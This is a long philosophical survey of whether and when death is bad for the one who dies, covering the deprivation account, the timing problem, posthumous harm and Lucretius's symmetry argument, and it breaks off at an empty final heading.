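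McMahan's repair depends on what we count as the cause of death. To imagine that someone did not die is to imagine that the cause did not operate, so if we describe the cause more broadly, we imagine away more of what threatened them. Without Ivan's shot, the officer would have died seconds later. But if the cause was his being shot in the charge, imagining it away removes Boris's bullet too, and the officer might have had a long and happy life. McMahan calls his solution a tentative sketch because it raises more metaphysical problems than he has space to address. Feldman gave a similar answer to the case, which Bergström (2014) discusses. According to Feldman, we should evaluate the fact that the man died young. In the nearest situation where he did not, perhaps he was wounded but recovered and lived happily for many years.

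This gives the right result for the officer, but we still need to know how broadly to describe a death. If we evaluate the fact that Joe died young, the nearest situation in which he didn't die young contains neither the bus nor the disease, and his death comes out about as bad as Schmoe's. One might reply that only the bullets should count as one cause, because they belonged to the same battle, whereas Joe's disease had nothing to do with the bus. But the officer's death would seem no less unfortunate if Boris had been a private enemy of his who was there by chance.

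It may be better to give up on a single verdict and ask separately how bad it was for Joe that the bus hit him and how bad it was for him that he died before he was thirty. The bus deprived him of about two months of life, while dying before thirty may have deprived him of fifty years. A rescuer needs the first answer, because pulling Joe out of the road would not cure his disease. His mother is grieving over the second loss. Similarly, the −5 in the table's third row is correct for the accident on the flight, while the traveller's dying before retirement might still have a value close to −600. Someone who accepts this has to stop talking about *the* badness of a death, which McMahan would regard as a defeat. But we already talk this way about other losses. If a burglar steals a painting the night before a fire would have destroyed it, the theft deprives the owner of one day with it, but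 the owner has still lost the painting.

### Lacks that do not seem to be harms

The formula also seems to imply harms where there are none. Most people's lives would contain more good if they were geniuses, but failing to be a genius doesn't seem to harm anyone. In the Stanford entry's other example, a friend decides to give you a winning lottery ticket but dies of a stroke before handing it over. Your life goes much worse than it would have, but it is odd to say that your friend's death harmed *you*. An Epicurean can use such cases to argue that even if a life that ends early is worse than a longer one would have been, the early ending may be no more of a harm than not being a genius.

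Feldman concluded from his −600 that dying on the flight would be a terrible misfortune. In *Disappointment, Sadness, and Death*, Draper (1999) objects that, by the same reasoning, he has suffered a terrible misfortune today by not finding Aladdin's lamp. He denies that a large negative result is enough to make something a misfortune or to give anyone a reason to be distressed, though he doesn't dispute the subtraction.

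Nagel had already seen that the account needs some restriction, and thought we must limit "how possible a possibility must be" before missing it counts as a misfortune. He also asked whether a limitation that is normal for a species can be a misfortune. Blindness is no misfortune for a mole, and it would not be one for human beings if it were our natural condition. But he was not satisfied that this gives us a reason to stop minding death. Unlike the mole, we have already enjoyed what we will lose. And if every human life inevitably ended in six months of physical agony, being normal would not make that any less unpleasant.

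Draper proposes that whether missing a benefit is a misfortune depends on what the person could reasonably have expected. If jury duty makes him cancel a long-awaited trip to Barcelona with his closest friends, he loses far less than he does by not finding the lamp. But only the cancelled trip is a misfortune, because he was very likely to go. If cold weather keeps someone from winning a million dollars for climbing Everest barefoot, that isn't a misfortune either, because although the weather certainly prevents a benefit, nobody could reasonably have expected to receive it. Lotteries fall in between. Having the wrong numbers is at most a very mild misfortune, but having the right numbers and dropping the ticket down a storm drain is certainly a misfortune.

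He therefore suggests a sufficient condition for an event to be a misfortune and for severe disappointment to be a fitting response. Other things being equal, both are true if the person was very likely to receive a large benefit, knew this and hoped for it, and the event prevented it and so made their life much less valuable. The phrase "other things being equal" allows for cases like that of a rich aunt who unexpectedly recovers from an illness. Her recovery may cost her heir a fortune, but it would be shameful for the heir to be disappointed by it.

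This condition fits most early deaths, because a healthy person of thirty can expect decades more. The death of a child born with a fatal disease doesn't meet it, since the child was never likely to live long. But Draper says a person can also suffer a misfortune by being arbitrarily denied a good that most other people receive, as this child is. His approach has more trouble with deaths in old age, when further years are neither likely nor usual, although he concludes that death at almost any age is apt to be a serious evil.

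Another option is to keep the formula without adding conditions. According to Rubio, Bradley accepts that lacking the lamp is a harm but distinguishes how harmful something is from how we should feel about it. On this view, a deprivationist who has shown that death is bad for someone must still answer what most people wanted to know, which is whether death is worth minding.

Shelly Kagan imagines cutting a good life of ninety years to fifty, ten, one, and finally a single second. Each cut seems to make things worse for the person, so never existing might seem worst of all. Yet when a person never exists, we don't usually think that anything bad has happened to anyone. Mosakas replies that never existing is different in kind from having a shorter life, because someone who never exists has no life that could have been longer. This explains why the account doesn't imply that we should pity people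 who never exist, but it doesn't make it any easier to believe that existing for one second could be the difference between an enormous loss and none.

### Making a death less bad by spoiling the future

If a death is bad because of the future it prevents, anything that makes that future worse also makes the death less bad. Suppose a woman is about to die and her favourite author is planning several more books. A friend could make her death less bad for her by persuading the author to stop writing. Some philosophers have called this consequence of the deprivation account "self-defeating", and Kirsten Egerstrom defends the account against the charge.

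Suppose the woman's life will be worth 500 if she dies now, and would have been worth 1,100 if she had lived to read the new books, or 1,080 if she had lived but the author had written nothing more. The friend's intervention changes the value of her death from −600 to −580, but her actual life is still worth 500. The friend has done nothing for her, because the intervention only lowered the value of a life she was not going to have. If she unexpectedly recovers, the intervention will have left her worse off by 20.

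The consequence is strange only if we assume that making a death less bad must be a kindness to the person. Missing a train to a party matters less if the party has been cancelled, but nobody would cancel a party to console a guest who had missed the train. Reducing the badness of death is therefore a poor goal on its own. Likewise, people who try to care less about their future may succeed in having less to lose, but if they do so by making their lives emptier, they are worse off while they are alive.

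### Unfinished projects

Demirli thinks death is bad both because it deprives people of future goods and because it interrupts their lives. David Furley and Martha Nussbaum emphasised interruption. People organise their lives around projects that take years, such as bringing up a child or writing a novel, and death stops them partway through. Demirli argues that deprivation and interruption can occur separately. Death can interrupt a project that matters to someone who is ill and has no future goods to expect. It can also deprive someone who lives entirely in the present of good years, even though they have no project to interrupt.

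The appeal to interruption has its own problem. If a parent dies while her child is an infant, and a foster family brings up the child exactly as she would have wished, her project succeeds, so death may seem not to have damaged it. Demirli replies that the parent wanted the child to be brought up well and also wanted to do it herself, and the foster family can fulfil only the first wish.

That seems true, and deprivationists who think only of lost pleasures overlook it. But it doesn't require a second account of death's badness. The formula does not specify what makes a life good, so a deprivationist can include bringing up one's own child, or finishing one's own book, among the goods that death prevents. Completing the project is then a future good that the ill person in Demirli's example can lose. Demirli's argument mostly affects hedonists, who would have to count the mother's loss as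 the loss of the pleasure she would have taken in her child.

### Whether the loss is serious enough

Rubio accepts that losing future goods can sometimes be a harm, but thinks it is the wrong sort of harm to account for the badness of death. On the deprivation account, he argues, death is bad because it has an opportunity cost, like missing a concert because one chose to visit an art exhibition. People incur opportunity costs all the time, yet they treat death as one of the worst things that can happen to anyone, and an adequate account would have to explain why.

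Rubio compares four events. An epidemic kills everyone in a remote village whose inhabitants had middling lives, and nobody elsewhere misses them. A group of card sharps have a 90 per cent chance of winning millions from a casino but lose, and they live middling lives instead of excellent ones. A pension fund makes a bad investment and has to cut its payments by one fifteenth. Hackers take a dating website offline for a day, and many people miss out on happy relationships that they never find elsewhere. Rubio stipulates that the total loss is the same in each case. If we could prevent only one of these events, he says, we would choose the epidemic, but the deprivation account implies that they are equally bad. Draper's condition does not help the account, because the card sharps and the pensioners had good reason to expect what they lost.

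The pension case is less persuasive than it looks, because each pensioner loses only a little while each villager loses everything they had left. Feldman's formula measures the loss to one person, and one can accept it without thinking that many small losses add up to something as bad as a death. The casino case avoids this difficulty, since one card sharp might miss out on as much as one villager loses. Most of us would still help the villager, but we might do so because the villager will otherwise have nothing more, while the card sharp will have an acceptable life either way. People often give priority to whoever would be left worse off, even when the amounts at stake are equal.

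Rubio expects the same problem for every account that explains the badness of death by its relation to other things, such as plans or desires, because some event other than a death will always stand in the same relation to them. He cites psychological research by Philip Tetlock and colleagues on "sacred values", such as life, which people resist trading off against ordinary goods. This research supports his prediction that people will rank the deaths as worst. But a deprivationist can reply that if people refuse to weigh lives against money at all, their ranking is weak evidence about how much a villager loses by dying.

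Rubio also considers two accounts on which death is bad for its own sake. The first says that the badness is intrinsic, meaning that it depends on nothing outside death itself. Rubio replies that death differs from birth only because it comes at the later end of a life. The direction of time probably depends on facts about the wider universe, such as its low entropy, or disorder, at the beginning, so the badness of death can't be intrinsic. The second account says that the badness depends partly on such outside facts. Rubio finds this one the most challenging. He objects that it doesn't easily explain why some deaths are worse than others, and that it implies a person's death would not harm them if the universe had started with much higher entropy. He admits that neither objection is conclusive, but thinks they show that the account explains very little.

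Rubio argues that we should fear death less. The argument relies on our strong sense that the epidemic is much worse than the other events, but Rubio then asks us to doubt the attitude behind that sense because no theory supports it. This is consistent, but a reader who is more confident about the epidemic than about Rubio's list of theories can reasonably conclude that the theories are incomplete.

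McMahan offers a fallback for anyone who still agrees with Epicurus that being dead is not bad *for* the dead. They can say that continuing to live is good for a person, and that death is bad because it prevents this good, without saying that death is bad for the person who dies. McMahan calls this badness "quasi-impersonal" and thinks it would be enough to explain why killing is wrong and why fearing death is not irrational. But it makes a death bad in the same way that, on his view, it is bad when someone whose life would have been worth living never comes into existence. Most people think a death is much worse than that, because someone had a life and lost it.

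## When death is bad for the one who dies

A toothache is bad for someone while it hurts. If death is bad for people because it deprives them of good years, it is much harder to say when they are worse off. Cyr follows the philosopher Jens Johansson in turning Epicurus's remark that we and our deaths never coincide into an argument about timing:

1. Whatever is bad for someone is bad for them at some time.
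2. At no time is death bad for the one who dies.
3. So death is not bad for the one who dies.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who accepts the harm thesis has to reject one of them. Examples such as toothaches support premise 1. Premise 2 is supported by the fact that death has not happened yet while a person is alive, and afterwards, on the termination assumption, nobody is left to be worse off.

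Suppose that Ruth, a botanist born in 1980, dies instantly and painlessly in 2020. She had been writing a guide to her island's plants since 2012, and nobody else could finish it. If she had not died then, she would have finished the guide and lived until 2060, happily except for a painful illness in her last two years. Philosophers have given five main answers to the question of when her death is bad for her.

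| Answer | Usual name | When Ruth's death is bad for her |
|---|---|---|
| At death | Concurrentism | At the moment in 2020 when she dies |
| Before death | Priorism | While she is alive, for example from 2012 to 2020 |
| After death | Subsequentism | From 2020 to 2058 |
| At no definite time | Indefinitism | At no time that anyone can pin down |
| Timelessly | Atemporalism | At no time, although her life as a whole is worse |

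### At the moment of death

Death happens at a particular time, and Bergström (2013) finds it fairly reasonable, at least at first sight, to say that a death is bad for someone at that time. Julian Lamont argued for this view by saying that people suffer a deprivation when an event ensures that they will not get or keep a good that was otherwise available to them. On his account, Ruth's death harms her when it occurs because it ensures that she will never finish her guide.

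But an event can guarantee a harm well before the harm occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of catching an infection that causes no symptoms until later. Catching it is bad for the patient, but she is worse off while she is ill, not on the day she caught it. Lamont's principle may not even pick out the moment of death. If a lorry killed Ruth because its brakes had failed in a way that made the collision unavoidable, the brake failure ensured her loss before she died. And if the moment of death is the first moment at which Ruth no longer exists, she is not there to be worse off, so the answer doesn't solve the problem of the missing person either.

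### While the person is still alive

George Pitcher, Joel Feinberg and Steven Luper held that death can be bad for people before it happens. This answer has the great advantage that somebody exists to suffer the harm. In 2015 Ruth badly wanted to finish her guide, and it was already true that she never would, though nobody knew it. On a desire theory of well-being, her life was therefore going less well in 2015 than she thought.

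Luper (2007) argues in *Mortal Harm* that the accident in 2020 can harm Ruth in 2015 without changing anything that happened then. Her death causes nothing in 2015, but it makes it true that she is then working on a book she will not complete. If she has an interest in completing it, that fact is against her interests even in 2015. Luper considers two assumptions, either of which would allow future events to matter in this way. If people have an interest only in particular projects, Ruth's death harms her from 2012, when she took up the guide. If they also have a lifelong interest in their lives going as well as possible, it harms her for as long as she lives.

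Many people find it hard to believe that anything was wrong with Ruth's life in 2015. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Badness of Death* (2014) quotes Ben Bradley's objection that if he wanted yesterday for it not to snow today, and it is snowing, then things are going badly for him today, if at all, not yesterday. *Whole-Life Welfarism* (Bramble 2014) quotes a similar remark by David Velleman, that we may say a happy adulthood compensated someone for a miserable youth, but not that it made the youth any less miserable.

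Bramble also argues that the frustration of existing desires cannot account for the whole loss. He imagines Luna, who dies before developing a deep interest in poetry. Her death deprives her of years of reading, but she never wanted them. Luper can reply that Luna always had an interest in her life going as well as possible. That would explain why losing the poetry is bad for her, but it also implies that someone who dies early is worse off throughout childhood, however happy it is. A hedonist can't give Luper's answer, because Ruth's pleasures and pains up to 2020 are the same whether or not she dies then.

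### Broken promises to the dead

Now suppose that Ruth dies after a short illness, with the guide almost complete. Her brother promises at her deathbed to have it published, but in 2021 he burns the manuscript. Many people think this is bad for Ruth as well as wrong. If so, it is a posthumous harm, a harm that someone suffers because of an event after their death. Nagel thought that breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead person, and suggested that for some purposes we can treat time as another kind of distance. As Cyr explains, a thief can harm me by stealing my bicycle while I am far away, and Nagel thinks an event distant in time can harm me too.

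The "before death" answer applies to the fire exactly as it applies to death, which makes the fire a good test of it. Ruth wanted people to have her guide, and the fire made it true while she was alive that they never would. On this answer, she was worse off in 2015 because of something her brother did in 2021, and she would have been worse off in the same way if a librarian had burned the only copy in 2121. Luper accepts this and thinks it is a strength that one explanation covers both death and later events. He asks us to imagine a dying author whose colleague admits to stealing her manuscript and says it will be destroyed a week after the author dies. The author can already see that this harms her interests.

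Others will conclude that if the answer has this implication, it was wrong about death too. But Ekendahl and Johansson show that the implication is hard to avoid on some desire theories. Suppose my life goes better now if I am doing things that will make people remember me after I die. Whether I am doing such things now depends on whether people remember me later.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an argument that the dead are immune to harm. Derek Parfit held that satisfying a desire we no longer have does nothing for our well-being. The dead have no desires, so perhaps nothing that happens after they die can matter to them. Parfit's claim seems right about a desire that someone has outgrown. If Ruth had lost interest in plants, the fire would hardly be a misfortune for her. But when she died, she still wanted people to have the guide.

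### During the years that death took away

The sedated guest in the deprivation account seems to be worse off during the celebration she misses. Bradley (2009), in *Well-being and death*, extends this idea to death, which he takes to be bad for someone at just those later times when they would otherwise have been living well. Feit (2015) had defended a somewhat similar view and now accepts Bradley's. They compare the person's well-being at a single time with what it would have been at that same time:

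*value of an event at a time = well-being then − well-being then if the event had not happened.*

Suppose that each of the 38 years up to 2058 would have been worth 10 to Ruth, and each of her last two years −5. If her well-being after death is zero, her death has a value of 0 − 10 = −10 in each of the 38 years and 0 − (−5) = +5 in each of the last two. The total is −380 + 10 = −370, which is what the deprivation formula gives if the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years. The answer explains both when Ruth is worse off and why her death is as bad as it is. On this calculation the later fire is not bad for her at any time, which Bradley will accept because he is a hedonist.

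The calculation requires us to say something about Ruth in 2040, when she no longer exists. Fischer, who also defends the "after death" answer, calls this the Problem of Predication. One response is that past and future things are as real as present ones. On this view, Ruth exists at a different point in time, much as someone in Peru exists at a different point in space, so in 2040 we can refer to her and say true things about her. David-Hillel Ruben's response is that people who no longer exist can still acquire properties when other things change. Socrates can become the subject of a seminar this year, although only the students change in themselves.

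Either response makes sense of the claim that Ruth lacks joy in 2040, but that claim doesn't establish how well off she is, because a bag of concrete lacks joy too.

### Zero, or no level at all

A dreamless sleeper, a corpse and a stone all lack pleasure and pain. Most people would be willing to say that the sleeper has a well-being of zero while asleep, but that a stone has no level of well-being at all. The "after death" answer, as Bradley and Feit defend it, requires the dead to have a well-being of zero, like the sleeper. If Ruth has no level of well-being in 2040, there is no number to compare with the 10 she would have had.

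In *Well-being and Death*, a review of Bradley's book, Luper (2009) argues that the dead, like the stone, have no level of well-being. Someone has a level of well-being at a time, he says, only if they then have the capacity for something good or bad. A sleeper keeps this capacity without using it, while a corpse has lost it and a stone never had it. He compares well-being with temperature, since the number 5 has no moving molecules but doesn't therefore have a temperature of zero.

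Luper thinks the same about supposed benefits. *Mortal Harm* describes a woman called McDougall, who dies in her sleep and would otherwise have faced only suffering and failure. Luper says she is not literally better off dead. Once she is dead, nothing can raise or lower her well-being, so the absence of suffering does her no more good than the absence of pain does a stone.

Bradley replies that a person, unlike a shoe, could have had positive or negative well-being at some time, and suggests that this may be why a dead person has a level of well-being and a shoe does not. But people also have temperatures at some times, and nobody thinks they still have one after being annihilated. In Bradley's other argument, a man called Kris does not care whether an anvil kills him instantly or leaves him in a coma for ten years before he dies. Bradley thinks this indifference makes sense only if the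 two futures are worth the same to Kris, and that Kris must therefore have a level of well-being even while dead. Luper agrees that the futures are worth the same, since each contains nothing good or bad for Kris and so adds up to zero. But a period can add up to zero for something that has no level of well-being during it, as every period does for a shoe.

Feit tries to show that the dead have zero well-being without giving them any properties in themselves. He thinks that if it is not the case that Ruth is pleased or in pain in 2040, her well-being then is zero. Carlson and Johansson (2017), in *Well-Being without Being?*, object that this may follow only for people who exist, and whether it holds for the dead is the point in dispute. They also observe that other scales do not work this way. Michael Jackson now has neither assets nor debts, but it would be odd to say that he has zero wealth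 and is therefore poorer than most Americans and richer than some. The inference has a further problem on objective list theories. If merely lacking friends and knowledge were enough to make someone badly off, all the dead would be badly off, which is absurd.

Bramble argues that even the sleeper has no level of well-being, rather than a level of zero. He imagines Rip, who has a very happy childhood and adulthood separated by an extremely long period of unconsciousness. If those years counted as zeros, Rip's average well-being would be very low, but it seems high. Bramble compares well-being to the volume of a sound. Turning a radio all the way down leaves no sound, rather than a sound of zero volume. Defenders of the zero level could reply that an average is a poor guide to how well Rip's life went. But if Bramble is right, the sedated guest isn't worse off during the party either, since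 she has no level of well-being then. The sedative would still have been bad for her, which would count against premise 1 even for the living.

The objections to a zero level seem stronger than the arguments for it. But defenders of the "after death" answer can make a weaker claim, which Luper's own distinction allows: because of Ruth's death, 2040 contains less that is good for her than it otherwise would have. This is true whether or not she has a level of well-being then, but it will not satisfy an Epicurean who wants a time at which Ruth herself is worse off. The question "when is death bad?" may be ambiguous. Fischer reports that Travis Timmerman distinguishes four readings and finds the "after death" answer true on two.

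### At no definite time

Nagel thought that we can locate the person who suffers the loss but not the misfortune itself. We can say only that "his life is over and there will never be any more of it". The same difficulty arises with other misfortunes that consist in a relation between a person and something elsewhere. If colleagues in another city despise a man who never learns of it, it is hard to say where his misfortune is, and we may not feel the need to.

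Lamont objected that nothing can take place at no particular time. William Grey replied that the harm has a time with blurred edges, like the onset of baldness. But as Luper points out, even a blurred period has to fall before, at or after death, so Grey still needs one of the other answers, and he chooses "after". Harry Silverstein denies that the question of when death is bad has an answer. He says that the death comes immediately after the person's life, that the person's possible feelings about it occur during that life, and that the evil itself is timeless. In his view, there is nothing more to say about timing. Luper complains that Silverstein's only reason for preferring this view to the "before death" answer is that the latter seems odd.

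### Timelessly

Fred Feldman said that a death is bad for its victim "eternally". Luper explains why this answer puzzled people. If I stubbed my toe yesterday, it will always be true that stubbing it was bad for me, but it was bad for me only while it hurt. Feldman seemed to have said when it is true that the death is bad for its victim, but his critics wanted to know when the victim is worse off.

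Atemporalists accept that there is no time at which death is bad for the one who dies. Ruth's life from 1980 to 2020 contains less good than the life she would have had from 1980 to 2060, and this comparison isn't tied to a date, just as 6 isn't less than 7 on a particular day. The deprivation formula already compares whole lives, so atemporalists don't have to claim anything about how the dead are faring. Bramble notes that one can give this answer on any of the leading theories of lifetime well-being.

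The main objection to this view, which Bradley pressed, is that it seems to make death a peculiar kind of evil. Illnesses and injuries make us worse off at particular times. If death is bad for some other reason, it may be impossible to say whether a given death is worse than a given injury. Bramble replies that illnesses and injuries are also bad because they make a whole life worse, and that they differ from death only in that they do this by making some of its days bad.

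Bramble also claims that an extra mild headache makes no difference to someone's life as a whole, and so is not bad at all. Someone with the headache would find this hard to accept. But his reply to Bradley doesn't depend on this claim, since one can hold instead that the headache makes the life very slightly worse. An Epicurean can still use Sušnik's distinction and say that the shorter life is worse without being worse for Ruth. But this is an objection to the deprivation account itself, and saying when death is bad would not answer it.

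### Which premise to reject

Those who locate the harm at, before or after death reject premise 2. So does Grey, who assigns the harm to a period, though a blurred one. Cyr thinks Nagel rejects it too, because a harm with an indeterminate time may still have a time. Silverstein and the atemporalists reject premise 1. Epicureans accept both premises.

Being unable to choose between the answers does not establish premise 2, because one of them may still be correct. Refuting every proposed time would establish it, but that would refute the harm thesis only if premise 1 were also true. The usual evidence for premise 1 comes from pains and illnesses, which are bad because of what they are like while they last. Deprivations are bad in comparison with the life the person would otherwise have had, and this does not obviously require the person to be worse off on a particular date. To defend premise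 1, an Epicurean needs an argument that does not assume all harms resemble pains and illnesses. Without one, the harm thesis can still be defended even if the timing question has no answer.

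## Non-existence before birth and after death

Ruth does not exist in 2040, after her death, but she also did not exist in 1940, before her birth, and hardly anyone would say that 1940 was bad for her. If the time before birth is no misfortune, it is hard to see why the time after death should be one. The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, used this comparison in the first century BC to attack the fear of death, in what philosophers call the symmetry argument. Schopenhauer later used the same comparison.

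### Lucretius's mirror

Lucretius compares the time before birth with the time after death twice in the third book of *De Rerum Natura* (*On the Nature of Things*, 1916 edition). In the first passage, he says that we felt no distress during the wars with Carthage, when the whole world shook and nobody knew who would rule it, because we did not exist yet. Once we are dead, he argues, nothing will be able to move our senses either, even if the earth mixes with the sea and the sea with the sky.

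In the second passage, Lucretius tells us to look back at the eternity before we were born, which was nothing to us. He describes it as a mirror in which nature shows us the time after our death. He asks whether anything there looks horrible or sad, and whether it is not "serener far than any sleep".

On the simplest reading, Lucretius means that being dead is no worse than not yet having lived. Warren (2001), in *Lucretius, Symmetry Arguments, and Fearing Death*, argues from the tenses of the Latin verbs that this is all he meant. Lucretius reasons that because the time before birth *was* nothing to us then, the time after death *will be* nothing to us then. If he had been describing how we feel now when we look back, he could easily have written that the earlier time *is* nothing to us. Warren finds no clear argument about present attitudes in the other ancient versions either, including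 those by Cicero and Plutarch.

On this reading, the argument adds little to what Epicurus already said. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it might reassure someone who imagines that being dead is dreadful or painful, but not everyone who objects to death imagines that.

The symmetry argument can also concern the length of a life. *An asymmetry* describes life as a brief flurry of activity that falls between two periods of non-existence and could be extended at either end. If it is bad that we die when we do rather than later, it seems just as bad that we are born when we are rather than earlier. Yet people who regret an early death do not regret a late birth, which looks inconsistent.

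This is a much more serious threat to the deprivation account than the simplest reading, which does not affect deprivationists because they never claimed that being dead is unpleasant. Kaufman observes in *Is Death Bad?* that saying death is bad because it deprives us of time alive helps Lucretius's argument, because the date of our birth seems to deprive us of time alive too. Suppose that every year of Ruth's life is worth 10. Her forty years from 1980 to 2020 are worth 400. If she had died in 2040, her life would have been worth 600, so by the deprivation formula her death in 2020 has a value of 400 − 600 = −200. If she had been born in 1960 and still died in 2020, her life would also have been worth 600, so by the same formula the lateness of her birth has a value of −200 as well.

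One response is that an earlier birth would not have given Ruth a longer life. Fred Feldman pointed out that when we imagine someone being born earlier, we usually move the whole life back, so that a Ruth born in 1960 dies in about 2000. Her late birth then deprives her of nothing. This is probably right about most people, but not about everyone. Shelly Kagan imagined that an asteroid will wipe out humanity next week. Most of its victims would have lived longer if they had been born much earlier, but they would surely be upset about the asteroid and not about their dates of birth. Deprivationists still have to explain this difference.

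### Whether anyone could have been born much earlier

Nagel argues in *Death* that the time before birth is not a loss because a person could not have been born much earlier. Suppose Ruth was born in 1980 and died in 2020. If she had not died then, she would have lived longer, so her death deprived her of those years. But anyone born much before 1980 would have been somebody else. Nagel adds that one person's possible lives can diverge from a common beginning, but lives with different beginnings cannot belong to the same person, even if they converge on the same ending.

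The claim that a person could not have been born much earlier usually rests on the idea that each of us had to come from a particular egg and sperm. If Ruth's parents had conceived a child much earlier than they conceived her, they would have had a different child.

McMahan tested the idea with a case involving frozen embryos. A couple want to have a child when they are older, but worry that conceiving late would increase the risk of a congenital defect. They use in vitro fertilisation while they are young, freeze the embryos and have one implanted fifteen years later. The person who develops from it seems to be the same person who would have developed if they had not waited. If so, she could have been born fifteen years earlier.

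Nagel anticipated this kind of difficulty in a footnote, where he reports Robert Nozick's suggestion that we might discover that people grow from spores that existed long before they hatched. If we then learned how to hatch the spores early, some people would live for thousands of years, and the rest of us could regret having hatched too late. Nagel thought this regret would still feel different from what many people feel about death. He suspected that his argument was too sophisticated to explain such a simple difference in attitude, and that the prospect of permanent nothingness involves more than lost possibilities. The frozen embryo example supports his suspicion. A woman who learned that she had spent fifteen years in a freezer would probably find it interesting, but learning that she would die fifteen years sooner than expected would be terrible news.

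Kaufman thinks we can defend Nagel's answer against the frozen embryo example by distinguishing the human organism from the person. The same organism could have started developing earlier. But we care about our memories, hopes and relationships, which Kaufman calls our "thick personhood", and these could not have begun much earlier than they did. He asks how he could have met his wife before she was born. He can easily imagine his biography continuing past tomorrow, but not beginning decades earlier. Since nobody can be deprived of something impossible, he concludes that not being born earlier deprives us of nothing.

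The Stanford entry notes that animalists, who think that we are human animals, reject this answer's assumption that a person is distinct from the organism. But even if they are wrong, and people mostly care about their biographies, the answer seems to rule out too much. Suppose lost paperwork sends a newborn girl to a neglectful family instead of a loving one. In the loving home she would have had different memories, friends and hopes, and perhaps a different language, so her biography would have been different from the start. Yet most people would say that *she* missed out on a happy childhood. If someone can miss out on a life with an entirely different biography, the woman from the frozen embryo can too.

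Travis Timmerman objected that the whole Milky Way could have formed earlier, and our biographies along with it. Kaufman replies that this possibility is too remote for missing it to count as a misfortune, and contrasts it with dying in a car crash tomorrow. He could also point out that shifting everything twenty years earlier does not make anyone's life longer. If the galaxy had formed twenty years earlier and Ruth had still died in 2020, then by 2000 she would have reached the point in her biography that she actually reached in 2020, and she would have lived another twenty years. The extra years would come at the end of her life, where deprivationists already say extra years matter.

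### The bias towards the future

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, used pain to examine the difference between past and future. In his best-known case, you wake up in hospital, where you have come for an operation that is safe but extremely painful and has to be done without anaesthetic. Patients take a drug afterwards that makes them forget it. The nurse knows that you are one of two patients, but not which one. Either you have already had a ten-hour operation, or you are about to have a one-hour operation.

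Most people would hope to be the first patient, even though that would mean nine more hours of agony over their lifetimes. They care much less about pain once it is over, even pain they would have done almost anything to avoid. Parfit (1984) calls this the bias towards the future, and says that we want to "get the pains behind us and to keep the pleasures before us".

If people have this bias in general, there is nothing peculiar about their attitude to death. Nagel came to think so too, and in *The View from Nowhere* he treats the difference between our attitudes to death and to the time before birth as one example of a more general asymmetry between future and past.

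Anthony Brueckner and John Martin Fischer used our bias toward the future to defend the deprivation account. They adapted Parfit's case to involve pleasure, because death deprives us of pleasures. You are in hospital to test a drug that causes an hour of intense pleasure and then makes you forget it. You don't know whether you took it yesterday or will take it tomorrow, and you hope it will be tomorrow. Brueckner and Fischer accept that we could have been born earlier, but think we are indifferent to the pleasures we missed by being born late, just as we are indifferent to pleasure that is already over. In their view, death is bad because it deprives us of future goods, which we do care about.

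But people rarely know which particular goods they will miss by dying, and Philosophical Disquisitions (2013) discusses an objection based on this. If a death is bad only because it deprives someone of specific experiences they now care about, it cannot be bad for someone who does not know what those experiences would have been. That conclusion is clearly wrong, but Brueckner and Fischer are not committed to it. You can want good things in your future without knowing what they are, just as you can look forward to a surprise party.

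A more serious objection is that the bias only explains why we feel differently about the two periods, while Lucretius was asking whether we *should*. Kaufman says Lucretius could agree that we are biased towards the future and reply that the bias is the problem. Many people also care much more about what will happen to them this week than in ten years, but this does not make it sensible to put off going to the dentist.

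Brueckner and Fischer can still say that their opponent has to criticise far more than the fear of death. If it is a mistake to care more about future goods than past ones, it is presumably also a mistake to be relieved when an operation is over. Someone who woke up in Parfit's hospital and hoped to be the patient whose operation was about to begin would seem very strange, but that doesn't prove they would be making a mistake. They would be hoping for a life with nine fewer hours of agony, and it is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with that.

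### Whether experiences lose their value

According to a 2015 proposal, the bias is justified because experiences lose their value for a person once they are past. If so, it makes sense to hope that the ten-hour operation is already over, because those ten hours would no longer be bad for you. The proposal also explains why a late birth is not worth regretting. The experiences Ruth would have had in the 1960s would have been worth something to her then, but they would be worth nothing to her now.

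The proposal that an experience loses its value by becoming past requires an A-theory of time, which holds that events really change from being future to being present and then past. On the opposing view, every event has a fixed place in a series, and calling a headache "past" only means that it came before the time of speaking, so nothing happens to the headache that could take away its badness.

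In an interview, Parfit (1995) said that the view that time really passes can seem to justify our bias towards the future. But he was inclined to accept the view that the passage of time is a myth and that "now" is no more objective than "I" or "here". He thought this view supports caring equally about past and future experiences.

Even if time really passes, the proposal has an awkward consequence. Suppose Ruth died in 2020. By 2100, all the experiences she missed would have been in the past even if she had lived to have them. They would have lost their value for her, so it seems that her death would no longer be bad for her. A defender could reply that we should judge a death by what lay ahead when it happened. But the deprivation formula gives no reason to prefer that date, because it compares whole lives and weighs every year in them equally, no matter when we make the comparison.

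### Plans, and everything being over

More years after 2020 would have allowed Ruth to finish her guide, while more years before 1980 might have contained other projects but would not have continued the one she cared about in 2020. The Stanford entry uses this difference to defend our attitude. People have goals as well as an interest in accumulating pleasure, and nobody can make plans for the past. It is reasonable to want a longer future more than a longer past because only a longer future lets us carry on with what we are doing.

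This seems a better answer to Lucretius than the bias alone, because it gives a reason for the preference. It also does not depend on whether time really passes. Plans are about the future because actions affect only what comes after them, and both theories of time can accept that.

Lucretius could ask why our actual plans should matter more than the ones we would have had if we had been born earlier. But people can only decide what to want by starting from what they already care about. A parent who might have had different children does not need to prove that the actual ones deserve more attention. This answer is weaker for people who have no long-term plans. Someone who lives for good company and good food would probably still prefer twenty more years ahead to twenty more behind, and long-term plans would not explain that preference.

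Such a person may not want everything to be over. The Stanford entry reports that Frances Kamm emphasises this, and it would explain why people mind permanent non-existence much more than a temporary gap. Nagel remarks that people are attracted to the idea of being frozen and revived, even after three hundred years, because it would feel to them like a continuation of their lives. Similarly, according to the Stanford entry, we would not be very upset about intervals of non-existence if machines took us apart and later rebuilt us. The time before birth resembles such an interval in one important way, because life comes after it.

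Kamm's point may be the missing element that Nagel suspected in his footnote. But a deprivationist can't just add it to the account. The formula measures how much good a death prevents, and someone whose remaining years are postponed by three centuries could have as much good in their life as someone who lives them now. If putting off the end is better even when nothing else is gained, the good that death prevents is not all that makes it bad.

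### Regretting a late birth as well

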